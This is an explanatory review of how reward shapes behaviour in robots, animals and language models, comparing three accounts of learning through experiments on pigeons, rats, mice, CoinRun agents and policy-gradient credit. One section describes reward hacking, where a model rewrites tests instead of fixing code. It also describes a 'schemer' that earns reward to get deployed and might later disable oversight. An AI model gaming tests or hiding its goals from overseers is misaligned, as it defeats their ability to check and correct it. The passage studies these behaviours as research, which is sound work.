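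The reward-prediction account can explain the recovery if it is modified, and the other two accounts can also explain it. Inhibition may be specific to the room where extinction took place, and a robot that wants presses may reasonably expect the trainer to be giving rewards again in the old room.

Quick relearning is just as ambiguous. Rodríguez-Lausell, Goold and colleagues (2026), in *Renewal and reacquisition of substance-associated relapse*, review evidence that drug-seeking restarts rapidly once the drug is available again. *Exploring the cognitive and motor functions of the basal ganglia* describes the neurobiology of fast relearning as poorly understood. In the REINFORCE example, the robot can relearn quickly without a memory of the presses or a wish for more of them, because a higher starting rate is enough. If extinction leaves it using the bin 10 per cent of the time, instead of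 the 1 per cent it started with, it gets back to 90 per cent in about 270 episodes rather than about 1,270.

### Why ordinary training leaves the accounts tied

Each time the robot succeeds, it sees rubbish above the bin, its gripper opens, the rubbish lands and the trainer presses the button. If the robot can think about presses, it may also be expecting one. The accounts make different predictions only when some of these happen without the others. That hardly ever occurs in ordinary training, so more of the same data doesn't help distinguish the accounts.

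Reward hacking separates reward from what a system's designers wanted, but not from the behaviour that earns it, so the accounts can still predict the same behaviour. A language model that rewrites the tests instead of fixing a program may be seeking a high score, or it may have a habit of rewriting tests because doing so earned high scores before. To distinguish these explanations, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about the grader. Behaviour shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and 86 points in versions trained to hack. This suggests that training a model to hack can also make it more of a reward-seeker, which a count of hacks could not have shown.

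In December 2025, Mallen and Shlegeris put the general problem into their behavioral selection model. They ask which patterns of computation cause themselves to survive training. Their tool is a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from each event to the events it brings about. For the robot, the main path would run like this:

pattern chooses an action → rubbish lands in the bin → trainer presses the button → training strengthens the pattern → pattern influences the robot in deployment → later consequences

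Deployment means the robot's use after training. A pattern is *fit* to the extent that its actions lead to its having influence there. Mallen and Shlegeris place three families of motivation on the graph according to what they aim at:

- A fitness-seeker aims at influence in deployment or at something shortly before it on the path, such as the press. A reward-seeker belongs to this family.
- A schemer aims at a later consequence. A robot that wanted to hoard batteries once nobody was watching would earn presses so as to be deployed.
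- A patchwork of narrower drives, which they call a kludge, aims at several things that tend to lead to selection. The robot might like emptying its gripper over the bin and looking busy when the trainer is in the room.

If each kind of agent is capable enough, they all put rubbish in the bin, and they all cheat when cheating earns more reward. The desire account predicts a reward-seeker, while Turner's shards would look more like the patchwork. On this model, neither has an advantage in training that an experimenter could see in the scores. The prediction that they behave the same way depends on training having a single best way to behave. If several ways earn equal reward, the different kinds of agent may settle on different ones, but an experimenter still couldn't tell them apart by their scores.

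Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, Mallen's follow-up, calls the three families approximately equal in fitness and says that other properties must determine which one emerges. For example, a schemer needs extra reasoning to check that earning reward still serves its long-term goal. That check never changes its behaviour in training, so it might disappear and leave a fitness-seeker. Such arguments are conjectures about which motivation training favours, and they don't help an experimenter interpret a learning curve. Two reward-seekers can also be indistinguishable. If the only reward comes at the end of the episode, a system that cares only about the reward following its current action behaves just like one that cares about the whole episode.

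In a 2026 clarification, Mallen stressed that motivations that produce identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different behaviour in deployment, where a schemer might disable oversight and a patchwork probably would not. He said the model's biggest omission is the effect of an AI system's own reflection and deliberation, which he thinks might be the dominant cause of its motivations, and that it also ignores some of the more concrete paths by which motivations arise. Finally, he expects cultural processes to shape AI systems' motivations during deployment, as they shape human ones, once the systems have better memory and communicate more with each other. If he is right, even a successful test of what reward produced in training could be a poor guide to the system's motivations a year later.

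### Different rewards, same best policy

A mathematical result shows that different reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal, so even perfect behaviour can reveal little about a goal. For example, suppose a robot takes one step to pick up rubbish and one step to drop it, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9. The same behaviour is then optimal under two reward functions. One gives 1 for dropping rubbish in the bin and 0 for everything else. The other gives 0.9 for picking rubbish up, 0 for putting it in the bin, −1 for dropping it on the floor and −0.1 for each step the robot spends just holding it.

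Picking up rubbish and putting it in the bin is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 under the first function and also 0.9 under the second, where the pick-up alone earns the reward. Picking up rubbish and dropping it on the floor is worth zero under both, since 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0. A robot that perfectly maximized either function would therefore behave the same way, although the first function seems to describe a preference for full bins and the second a preference for picking things up.

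Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out exactly how much of this ambiguity remains. Even with unlimited data, the best policy in one environment is compatible with a large class of changes to the reward function. Some of these changes, including the one in the example, preserve the best policy in every environment, so no experiment on a perfect agent's choices could detect them. Others affect the best policy once the environment changes. An agent that wants presses and one that wants rubbish in the bin have the same best actions while the trainer presses for every piece, but different ones once the trainer stops.

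Skalse and colleagues also prove that, if reward can depend on the state an action leads to, two reward functions can be equivalent in training and differ by any amount wherever actions have different effects in the new environment. They suggest that data from several environments can reduce the ambiguity. This is a good reason to change something after training, but the accounts must predict different behaviour after the change.

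### Moving the coin in CoinRun

An experiment by Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) shows that a change can distinguish between two possible goals without distinguishing between the three accounts. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gave a reward of 10, and nothing else gave any. During training, which covered 100,000 computer-generated levels and 200 million time steps, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agent still got through the levels competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

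The agent sometimes touched the coin on its way through the level, so the raw count can be misleading. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that, in a repetition of the experiment, the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the difference.

The experiment shows that rewarding an agent for reaching a coin needn't produce an agent that pursues coins, but it doesn't show why. On the active-cognition account, the routine for running right was active whenever reward came, so reward strengthened it. On the reward-prediction account, being near the right-hand end predicted reward as well as the coin did, so learning about position first could have blocked learning about the coin. On the desire account, the agent may have wanted reward and reasonably believed that it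 was at the end of the level. An agent that chased the coin instead would have fitted all three accounts equally well, because the coin was also in view when reward came, predicted reward, and was a sensible place to look for it.

Varying the coin's position during training reduces the failure. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when just 2 per cent of training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere. Whether the literal active-cognition rule predicts a large improvement from the 2 per cent change depends on how strength turns into action. If the agent collects the coin equally often in both kinds of level, the coin is present for every reward and the far end for about 98 per cent of them, so the two cues should be nearly equal in strength. An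 agent that divides its efforts in proportion to strength would hardly change, while one that always follows the stronger cue would switch to the coin completely.

One further observation does provide some evidence against a version of the desire account. During training, a second part of the network, the *critic*, estimated future reward. Langosco and colleagues compared its estimates on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin, and found that the coin made no discernible difference. The critic gave its highest values next to the end wall. When they made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases where it got that far. If the critic's estimate were the agent's belief about reward, an agent that wanted reward should have stopped at the wall or come back to it. A defender can reply that the part of the network that chooses actions doesn't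 use the critic's output, so any beliefs that guide the agent could be elsewhere.

### A quick test for a proposed design

The passable wall was informative because what happened was inconsistent with one specific hypothesis. Anyone planning an experiment can check in advance whether any possible observation would contradict at least one of the accounts. If none would, the design can't separate them, however many subjects it includes.

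Doubling the reward for each piece of rubbish to see whether the robot works harder would not distinguish between the three accounts. All three allow it to work harder, and if it doesn't, a defender of any of them can say that it was already working as hard as it could. The belief test is better because its result could count against the desire account. A robot that wants presses should stop using the bin once it believes that only using the floor earns them.

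Experimenters need to write down any added assumptions, such as inhibition, before the first trial. An experimenter who adds inhibition to the active-cognition account only after seeing the decline hasn't tested that account.

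## Changing when reward arrives

When a trainer presses the button a few seconds late, the same action still earns the press, but the robot may be doing something else when it arrives. For example, the robot might drop its rubbish and then sometimes spin on the spot while it waits. On the active-cognition account, a late press should strengthen spinning, and it should strengthen binning less than a prompt press would. On the reward-prediction account, any gain in spinning should be temporary if the robot spins as often after dropping rubbish on the floor as after putting it in the bin. The desire account makes no clear prediction, because a robot that wants presses will spin only if it believes that spinning helps it get them.

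This comparison works only if whatever fills the gap varies independently of reward. If the robot spins mostly after using the bin, a spin predicts a press and gets credit under both accounts. The gain must also last, because under the Rescorla-Wagner rule an idle cue gains some strength early on and loses it later.

### How an eligibility trace divides the credit

Many learning algorithms handle delayed reward with an *eligibility trace*, a fading record of what the learner recently did, saw or computed. Each event raises its own trace, which then shrinks by a fixed proportion at every step. When reward arrives, the algorithm adjusts the value or weight linked to each event in proportion to what remains of its trace.

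If a trace keeps 0.8 of its value at each step and the press comes four steps after the rubbish lands, binning's trace falls from 1 to 0.8, 0.64, 0.51 and finally 0.41. If the robot is spinning when the press comes, the spin has a trace of 1 and gets about two and a half times as much credit as binning. If it spins at all four steps and the traces add up, spinning has a trace of 0.51 + 0.64 + 0.8 + 1 = 2.95 and gets about seven times as much credit as binning.

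The result over many episodes depends on what the trace records. Suppose the robot uses the bin in half of its episodes, and only using the bin earns a press. At the fourth step, the robot is equally likely to spin or do nothing. If the trace records activity, spinning gains 1 unit in the quarter of episodes that contain both a spin and a press, an average of 0.25 per episode. Using the bin gains 0.41 units in half of the episodes, an average of about 0.2, so spinning gains more even though it doesn't earn the press.

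In a policy gradient algorithm, the trace records slopes instead. Spinning is independent of the press, so the average change in its logit is zero, as it was for the idle reward-thought. With a learning rate of 1 and no baseline, the logit for binning rises by 0.5 × 0.41 = 0.205 in each rewarded episode. Averaged over all episodes, the rise is about 0.1, compared with 0.25 without the delay. The delay therefore slows the learning of binning but gives spinning no lasting credit.

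Random drift can hide this in a short run, as it can with the robot's thoughts. With a learning rate of 0.1, the binning logit rises by about 0.1 over the first ten episodes, while the spinning logit typically drifts up or down by about 0.11. After a hundred episodes, the rise is roughly 0.95 and the typical drift is roughly 0.4. Both kinds of trace make binning slower to learn, so the slower learning isn't evidence for either account.

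### Pigeons fed by the clock

Skinner's *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948) is the most famous evidence that reward strengthens whatever behavior comes just before it. Hungry pigeons could eat for five seconds every 15 seconds, whatever they did. Six of the eight developed clear rituals. One turned counter-clockwise, another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and two swung their heads like pendulums. Skinner reasoned that each delivery of food strengthened whatever the bird was doing at the time, which made the bird more likely to be doing it at the next delivery. A one-minute interval was much less effective at producing rituals. He attributed this partly to birds doing other things during the longer gap, which made the next delivery less likely to coincide with the same act.

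One bird's history supports Skinner. It hopped from side to side, and after he stopped the food, it hopped more than 10,000 times before it nearly quit. The hop came back when the food did. But after Skinner extinguished it a second time and restarted the food, the bird began walking about the cage instead, and the hop never returned. The walking looks like a new accident in the same bird and cage.

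Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated the study and recorded what each bird was doing in every second between meals. They gave four pigeons food either every 12 seconds or at irregular intervals averaging about 8 seconds. The birds' behaviour settled into two kinds. Soon after eating, they did things such as turning, flapping or pecking the floor, which Staddon and Simmelhag called interim activities. Later in the interval, they began a terminal response, which continued until the food arrived. This was nearly always pecking at the wall that held the food hopper.

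Accidental strengthening does not easily explain how pecking developed. During the first few sessions, three of the four birds spent more time with their heads in the hopper opening than on anything else, and this was what they were most often doing when food came. If food strengthens whatever a bird is doing when it arrives, they should have kept doing this. Instead, the head-in-hopper behavior dropped out abruptly and pecking took its place. One bird, which had not pecked the wall before, made the change between its seventh and eighth sessions.

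The timing of the pecks fits reward prediction somewhat better. The irregular schedule never delivered food between 13 and 21 seconds into an interval, and two birds pecked slightly less during part of that period, so they seem to have learned when food was likely. But pecking didn't predict food any better than putting the head in the hopper did, so prediction doesn't explain why the birds pecked. Staddon and Simmelhag suggested that a bird that expects food starts doing what food normally makes it do, though they granted that this doesn't cover every case.

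Even the pecking doesn't always appear. Timberlake and Lucas (1985), in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, fed four pigeons every 15 seconds in a large chamber. Within the first two sessions, all four began behaving almost identically. They bobbed their heads, stepped from side to side and bumped the hopper wall with their breasts, but never pecked it. Accidental reinforcement is unlikely to produce such similar behaviour, and the lack of pecking counts against Staddon and Simmelhag's explanation. Timberlake and Lucas concluded that regular feeding brings out parts of a pigeon's normal food-seeking behaviour. In later experiments, they could modify this behaviour within limits by making food depend on it.

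In *Upon Further Reflection*, Skinner stood by his account, saying that he had repeated the demonstration many times in lectures and that the ritual had an "unpredictable topography". Both sides may have seen real effects, since Staddon and Simmelhag thought some of the rituals Skinner described were interim activities, which varied more from bird to bird. An animal's own behaviour is a poor filler for a timing experiment because the feeding schedule may have produced it. It is better to assign different fillers to different animals at random and see whether each animal comes to favour the one it was given.

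### Reward acting on recent memory

Skinner's explanation concerns the act that a reward happens to catch. Killeen (1994), in *Mathematical Principles of Reinforcement*, proposed that reward strengthens everything in the animal's recent memory, with the most recent events strengthened most. Each new response takes up a fraction β of memory and shrinks everything older:

M(new) = β × latest response + (1 − β) × M(old)

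If β is a quarter, the last four responses before reward have weights of 25, 19, 14 and 11 per cent, starting with the most recent. This is an eligibility trace with a decay of 0.75, but it fades with each response rather than with each second. An earlier response should therefore lose more weight when more responses occur during a delay of the same length. If the robot makes four movements during a four-second delay, binning keeps 32 per cent of its original weight, but if it makes only one, binning keeps 75 per cent. An experimenter can test this by holding the delay constant and varying the number of movements.

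Killeen estimated β by rewarding four pigeons for speeding up or slowing down their pecking. The criterion was a weighted average of the recent times between pecks, and he varied the weight of the latest one. He assumed that a bird learns fastest when this weighting matches its own memory. Three learned fastest when the latest time made up a quarter of the average, and the fourth when it made up half.

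He also cites an experiment by Catania in which pigeons earned food with sequences of four pecks on two keys, A and B. When the sequence was four pecks on A, almost 90 per cent of their pecks were on A. When it was three on B and then one on A, only about 30 per cent were on A, even though the last peck before food was on A in both cases. Reward therefore affected the earlier pecks as well as the last one. But the birds had to make those earlier pecks to get the food, so the pecks also predicted it. The reward-prediction account can explain the result equally well.

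Killeen points out that even measuring the effect of a delay is awkward. Suppose food is due two seconds after a peck and the bird pecks again after one second. If the experimenter restarts the clock, pecking postpones food and the bird learns to stop. If the experimenter ignores the second peck, the food may reinforce that peck instead of the first, because it is closer to the food. Disabling the key during the delay doesn't solve the problem, because the darkened key then signals that food is coming. Giving a robot only one piece of rubbish per episode avoids these problems, because the robot can't repeat the act and the rubbish is gone whether it landed in the bin or on the floor.

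Animals also repeat some responses regardless of reward. *Behavioral variability, elimination of responses, and delay-of-reinforcement gradients* reports how likely rats were to repeat a response in the next interval, depending on how long before the reward they had made it. As that delay grows, the fitted curve falls exponentially towards a constant, which is the likelihood of repeating responses made long before the reward. Only the part of the curve above that constant should count as an effect of timing.

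Some credit seems to reach back much further than four responses. In *Dynamic Interactions between Induction and Reinforcement in the Organization of Behavior*, López-Tolsa and Pellón (2025) describe rats that received food 30 seconds after their twentieth lick at a water spout. These rats came to lick about 40 times a minute, while rats that received food at the same times whatever they did licked about 10 times a minute. A trace that lost a fifth of its strength every second would have almost vanished after 30 seconds. López-Tolsa and Pellón still hold that closeness in time is enough for reinforcement, and that a contingency works by arranging many such close pairings. The rats could keep licking during the delay, so some licks came less than 30 seconds before the food. But most of the licking was early in the interval, so a short trace is unlikely to explain the result on its own.

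### Dopamine after a chosen movement

Tang, Paixao and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic behaviour restructuring mediates dopamine-dependent credit assignment*, avoided many of the problems with food and levers. They fitted mice with motion sensors, used software to sort each animal's spontaneous movements into more than 30 types, and picked one type as the target. Whenever a mouse made that movement, a laser immediately stimulated its dopamine neurons, which had an effect similar to an unexpected taste of sugar. The neurons responded to the laser in 15 mice but not in the 10 controls.

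The target movement became more frequent within 10 to 15 stimulations. At first, similar movements also became more frequent, as did movements the mouse tended to make in the few seconds before stimulation. Movements that usually came after stimulation did not become more frequent. As training went on, many of the extra movements declined again, and the target came to dominate. The software almost never triggered the laser for the wrong movement, so its errors don't explain the early spread.

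We would expect the early spread if each burst of dopamine strengthened everything with a trace, and Tang and colleagues interpret it in roughly this way. The later narrowing looks like what the reward-prediction account predicts, since only the target reliably led to stimulation. But a rule that only adds strength might also produce it, because the target gets the largest addition every time and a mouse that spends more time on the target has less time for everything else. The desire account fits too, because a mouse that wanted stimulation but wasn't sure what had caused it might try similar movements before settling on the right one. Imposing a movement at random in the second before some stimulations would better separate the reward-prediction account from the rule that only adds strength.

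In another experiment, the mice had to make two movements in order, with any amount of other behaviour in between. Fourteen of fifteen eventually learned to do so. Those that had left a long gap between the two movements before training took more sessions. In these slow learners, credit initially narrowed onto the second movement, and narrowed onto the first only once that had begun to occur within a few seconds of the dopamine. They often improved suddenly when the typical gap fell below about two to four seconds.

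This is good evidence that dopamine's direct effect reaches back only a few seconds. But the experiment didn't control the delay, because the mice set the gaps themselves, and a pair of movements that a mouse rarely makes close together could be harder to learn for some other reason. Tang and colleagues checked several alternatives, including how similar the two movements were and how often the mouse had made the sequence before training, and none explained the difference in learning speed.

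### Old choices that return at feedback

People can learn from the result of a decision they made much more than a few seconds earlier. In *Neural mechanisms of credit assignment for delayed outcomes during contingent learning*, Witkowski, Rondot and colleagues scanned people's brains while they chose between two shapes, each of which led to one of two gift cards with a changing probability. In one condition, participants saw the result of a choice after a short delay, and in the other they made another choice first.

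In the simpler condition, a classifier could identify which shape the person had chosen using activity at the time of feedback in the lateral orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes, and the hippocampus, which is important for memory. In the condition with an intervening choice, the same analysis found no reliable signal overall. But the classifier could detect the earlier choice in those regions on trials where the lateral frontal pole had represented it while the intervening result was on screen. The brain thus seems to keep track of a choice while its result is pending and to represent it again when that result arrives.

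Timing is a weaker test if an old choice can be active when reward comes, because the active-cognition account can then also predict that the choice keeps its credit, however long the delay and whatever fills it. A random filler that gained lasting strength would count against the reward-prediction account. If the filler gains nothing and the original choice keeps its credit, the result counts against the active-cognition account only if the experimenter can show that the learner didn't bring the choice back to mind. Using a robot whose network keeps no memory from one step to the next would rule out such recall.

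The study doesn't show that people work out causes by reactivating old choices, because Witkowski and colleagues deliberately told participants which choice each result belonged to. Brain scans of this kind are also too slow to show exactly when a choice becomes active. They measure activity without changing it, so the reactivation may accompany learning rather than cause it.

### When timing matters in language-model training

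Changing when reward arrives often can't distinguish the accounts in language models, because the training program can give every token (a word or part of a word) the same credit. Suppose a model writes a 500-token response and the grader gives it one score. The usual form of GRPO turns that score into an advantage of, say, +0.4 and applies it to every token. If the experimenter records the score at token 300 instead of token 500, and the program still credits the whole response without discounting, each token still gets +0.4. The trained model will be the same apart from random variation.

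Whether the grader takes a second or an hour also makes no difference, provided the program waits for the score before continuing training. The program calculates the update by running the entire response through the network again, so the last token is no more active at that point than the first. Equal advantages can still produce different changes because the slopes differ from token to token, but moving the reward doesn't alter the slopes.

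Other training set-ups do respond to timing:

| Set-up | What happens when the reward moves |
|---|---|
| Each token gets credit only for reward that comes after it | If the reward moves earlier, tokens written after it lose their credit |
| The program discounts later rewards | If the reward moves later, earlier tokens get less credit |
| A critic estimates future reward, and the program gives less weight to distant prediction errors | Credit shifts a lot early in training, and much less once the critic is accurate |
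| Each step of a solution gets its own score, and only that step is credited | The credit moves with the score |

Discounting can be severe over a long response. If each token of delay multiplies the reward by 0.99, a token written 400 tokens before the reward gets less than 2 per cent of it. Discounting also favours shorter responses, because a model that finishes sooner loses less of its reward. If responses get shorter after the experimenter adds a delay for each token, the model may simply be learning that shorter responses now receive more reward.

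The set-up with a critic is the most useful for comparing the accounts. Suppose the program multiplies the weight of a prediction error by 0.95 for each token of distance, and the critic initially predicts zero everywhere. A token written 20 tokens before a reward of 1 then gets a credit of about 0.36, and one written 100 tokens before it gets about 0.006. Filler near the end therefore gets most of the credit in any one rewarded response, which matches the active-cognition account. Later, the critic may have learned that a particular reasoning step raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.9. That step now gets a credit of 0.4 as soon as the model writes it, however late the reward comes, and filler that leaves the estimate at 0.9 gets nothing on average. Two experimenters could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same algorithm if one examined the credits early in training and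 the other examined them late.

Before paying for a training run, an experimenter can print the credit the program would assign to each token with the reward in its original place and in its new one. If every token gets the same credit in both cases, the experimenter can't distinguish the accounts by moving the reward.

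## Changing whether reward depends on the action or cue

A trainer can also keep the timing the same and change what the button press depends on. Suppose the trainer presses the button 60 per cent of the time when the robot uses the bin, then starts pressing it just as often when rubbish lands on the floor. Binning is still followed by a press as often as before, so the literal active-cognition rule strengthens it just as much. On the reward-prediction account, binning should stop getting stronger, because it no longer helps predict whether a press is coming. A robot that wants presses no longer has a reason to prefer the bin once it notices the change.

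### Shocks without the tone

Rescorla (1968), in *Probability of Shock in the Presence and Absence of CS*, made this kind of change using electric shocks instead of rewards. The CS, or conditioned stimulus, was a two-minute tone. Rats that had learned to press a lever for food then spent five sessions without the lever and heard 12 tones in each. One group also received 12 shocks a session at random times, whether or not the tone was on. For another group, Rescorla left out every shock that would have come outside a tone.

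The two groups of rats received about the same number of shocks during the tone, and one group also received shocks when the tone was off. A rule that strengthens fear of whatever is present when a shock occurs predicts that both groups will fear the tone equally. But when the tone later sounded while the rats were pressing for food, only the group without the extra shocks pressed much less. A third group received as few shocks in total as that group, delivered at random times, and hardly reacted to the tone, so the total number of shocks doesn't explain the difference.

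In a second experiment, Rescorla gave ten groups of rats different chances of shock during the tone and between tones. For any given chance during the tone, the rats feared the tone less when shocks between tones were more likely, and they showed little or no fear when the two chances were equal. Rats with a 10 per cent chance of shock in each tone and no shocks between tones feared the tone more than rats with a 40 per cent chance at all times, even though over 60 tones the first group would have had about 6 shocks during the tone and the second about 24.

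These results also count against the version of the active-cognition account in which reward strengthens whatever has just started running, because a tone that began ten seconds before a shock was equally new to rats in every group.

Rescorla considered two ways that pairing could still explain the learning. Shocks without the tone might build up a separate inhibition that cancels the fear. This is possible, but the inhibition would have to cancel the fear almost exactly at each of the three shock rates he tried. Alternatively, the rats might have learned to fear the tone but not attended to it in the test, because the extra shocks had drawn their attention elsewhere. Rescorla replied that inattention can't explain earlier experiments in which a cue for the absence of shock reduced fear.

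### Free rewards for an action

In 1980, Hammond applied the same idea to actions, using rats that pressed a lever for water. The procedure divides a session into one-second periods that the animal can't detect. Reward has one probability in periods with a press and another in periods without. Rats press less when the experimenter raises the second probability to match the first. Psychologists call this change in reward probability *contingency degradation*.

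A drop in pressing is harder to interpret than a drop in fear of a tone. Free water also arrives while the rat is grooming or sniffing, so the literal active-cognition rule strengthens those activities, which may displace pressing. A rat that wants water and has noticed that it no longer depends on pressing will also stop pressing.

Under policy gradient, the expected change in binning is zero when the bin and the floor earn equally many presses, so a robot that uses the bin 99 per cent of the time keeps doing so, apart from random drift. A penalty of 0.05 of a press for using the bin would eventually reduce binning, but with a learning rate of 0.1, the average update would take about 22,000 episodes to bring it from 99 to 50 per cent. A robot that acts on beliefs about presses could stop as soon as it had worked out the new rule, so how quickly binning falls is better evidence of which kind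 of robot it is than whether binning falls.

Tests show that people do not always act on what they know about a contingency. In *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation*, participants could press a space bar to win 25p at a time. After each two-minute block, they judged how far pressing had caused the rewards. As the title indicates, the judgements of people with the disorder did not match their pressing. Measuring only their pressing would have led to the wrong conclusion about what they knew.

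*The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* reports an experiment in which people trained for a long time with a positive contingency, which then became negative. The extra training was expected to create a habit that would slow their adjustment to the change, but the test detected no habit. The participants may not have formed one, or the test may be unable to detect it.

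Even the usual definition of contingency can give the wrong prediction. In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) trained mice to expect water after an odour, A. Odour A came on 40 per cent of trials, and water followed it 75 per cent of the time. Another 20 per cent of trials had an odour that never led to water, and on the rest nothing happened. For some mice, the experimenters then gave water without warning on three quarters of the empty trials. These mice licked less in response to A over the next five sessions. Other mice got the same extra water after a third odour, and their licking to A did not fall.

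The chance of water without A rose from 0 to 0.5 in both groups, which reduced A's contingency from 0.75 to 0.25. Qian and colleagues attribute the difference between the groups to what a mouse expects just before it smells A. If free water can come at any moment, the mouse already expects some, so A raises that expectation less. If an odour always comes first, a mouse that smells nothing can expect no water for the next few seconds.

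They compare this rise in expectation to the advantage in policy gradient algorithms, which they equate, under ideal conditions, with an action's causal effect. The advantage doesn't exactly match the causal effect, because it also depends on how likely the action is to be chosen. When a robot chooses between two actions, the advantage of the first is (1 − p)(s₁ − s₀), where p is the probability of choosing the first action, and s₁ and s₀ are the chances of reward after the first and second actions. As p approaches 1, the advantage shrinks towards zero, although the action's effect on the chance of reward, s₁ − s₀, stays the same.

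### Blocking

Kamin's blocking experiment presents a tone together with a light that already predicts reward, so the tone is paired with reward but adds no information. If the light has had ten rewarded trials on its own and the learning rate (αβ) is 0.3, the Rescorla-Wagner rule gives the light a strength of 1 − 0.7¹⁰ = 0.972, which leaves a prediction error of 0.028. The tone then gains 0.3 × 0.028 = 0.0085 on its first trial. If the light and the tone are both new, the error is 1 and the tone gains 0.3, about 35 times as much.

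This difference persists with more trials because the light and the tone divide the remaining error equally. The tone levels off at about 0.014 when the light has already been trained and at 0.5 when both are new.

The literal active-cognition rule gives the tone the same gain in both cases, because the tone is on whenever reward comes. The rule that credits whatever has just started running does too. Blocking is evidence against both rules, but not against policy gradient.

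Suppose the robot uses the bin 97 per cent of the time when a light is on. The bin always earns a press, the floor never does, and the baseline is 0.97. A tone is now added to the light, and the robot uses the bin and earns another press. With a learning rate of 1, the weight from the tone to the bin rises by the advantage times the slope, 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009. A second robot, for which both cues are new, uses the bin half of the time and has a baseline of 0.5. The same event raises its weight by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

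The baseline makes the blocking look more complete than it is. It leaves the average change per trial at 0.029 for the trained robot and 0.25 for the new one. But nearly all of the trained robot's average now comes from the 3 per cent of trials on which it uses the floor and gets nothing. In an experiment with eight trials of light and tone, 78 per cent of trained robots would never make that mistake, and their weight for the tone would rise by almost nothing. Without a baseline, the same eight successes would raise it by about 0.2.

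Blocking therefore rules out only the simplest active-cognition account. It is compatible with Turner's revised claim, that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. It is also compatible with the desire account, because a robot that wants presses doesn't need the tone if it already knows from the light what to do.

### Undoing blocking with dopamine

If animals learn nothing from a fully expected reward because it produces no prediction error, creating an artificial error should undo blocking. Dopamine neurons are the obvious place to create one. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* describes recordings in monkeys where 55 to 80 per cent of these neurons fired more for an unexpected reward, fired less when an expected reward did not come, and did not change their firing when a fully expected reward came.

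In *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013) first showed ordinary blocking in rats that entered a port for sugar water. They then repeated the procedure in three groups of rats, using a laser to activate dopamine neurons in two of them. All the rats learned that a sound meant sugar. Over the next four days, the sound was played together with a flashing light. During this phase, one group received one second of stimulation each time sugar arrived, and another received it between trials. In the third group, the laser had no effect on the neurons.

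When the light later came on alone, the rats stimulated at reward responded to it more than either control group did on the first test trial. Averaged over all three trials, the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.055), so the reversal of blocking rests mainly on one trial per rat. Experiments on extinction strengthen the general conclusion. Steinberg and colleagues replaced the sugar with plain water, and later withheld it altogether. In both cases, stimulation when sugar was due kept the rats responding more than the controls. In the second case, the difference persisted the next day, without the laser.

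The experimenters tested whether stimulation made the sugar taste better by pairing stimulation with one of two equally liked flavours, and the rats showed no preference for that flavour afterwards. It is harder to rule out that stimulation acted as an additional reward, since rats will work for it. Steinberg and colleagues think it unlikely that the rats learned separately about sugar and stimulation, because blocking shows that cues compete. But an unexpected extra reward would also produce a prediction error, so the rats could still learn about the light even if the cues competed.

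The experiment doesn't show that dopamine picks out the informative cue. The light was on whenever stimulation occurred, so a rule that strengthens every active cue whenever dopamine is released also predicts the result. A defender of the active-cognition account can say that the dopamine burst is the real reward signal, and that blocking occurs because the sugar arrives without it.

It is also unclear what the rats learned. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reports three experiments in which stimulation led rats to associate a cue with what came next, without the cue itself gaining value. The rats with the flashing light may likewise have learned that it signaled sugar. Their going to the port doesn't show whether they had learned this or had come to value the light.

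### Prediction errors or retrospective causes

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, dispute that dopamine signals prediction error. In their model, ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations), an animal that receives a reward looks back to see whether a cue came before it more often than expected by chance. Dopamine, in this model, marks events whose causes are worth learning.

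If a tone sounds 20 times and the only two rewards both follow it, reward follows 10 per cent of tones, but a tone precedes 100 per cent of rewards. ANCCR stores the backward-looking figure and multiplies it by the number of rewards per tone to get the forward-looking one (1 × 2/20 = 0.1). When rewards stop, the forward-looking prediction falls to zero, but the stored figure doesn't change.

Both models predict blocking and its reversal, so the laser experiment doesn't distinguish them. Jeong and colleagues ran eleven tests where the models' predictions differ. In one, mice with no experience of sugar received drops of it at random, every 12 seconds on average. A prediction error should be largest for the first drops and shrink slightly as the mice come to expect sugar in that place, but the dopamine response grew. In another test, mice that had learned that a tone led to sugar began receiving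 extra sugar between tones. The tone was still a reliable signal, but the dopamine response to it fell faster than in extinction.

Qian and colleagues showed that prediction error can explain a fall like this if the animal also predicts reward while it waits between cues. Extra sugar then raises the expectation before the tone, so the tone adds less to it. Their results with a third odour also count against ANCCR. Odour A came before half of the water in both groups, so ANCCR predicts similar dopamine responses to A. But the response fell much less in mice whose extra water had its own odour, and none of 21,000 combinations of ANCCR's settings reproduced this. Predicting reward during the wait doesn't explain the growing response in the inexperienced mice, though, because it makes the error smaller.

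In the preprint *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026) tested what makes an animal lose an association. Mice learned that tones A and B each led to sugar half the time. One group then heard only A, without sugar, until they stopped licking in response. When A led to sugar again, they relearned the association within a few trials. A second group had unrewarded A trials mixed with rewarded B trials. When A was rewarded again, these mice relearned the association no faster than they had first learned it, and 40 per cent never relearned it.

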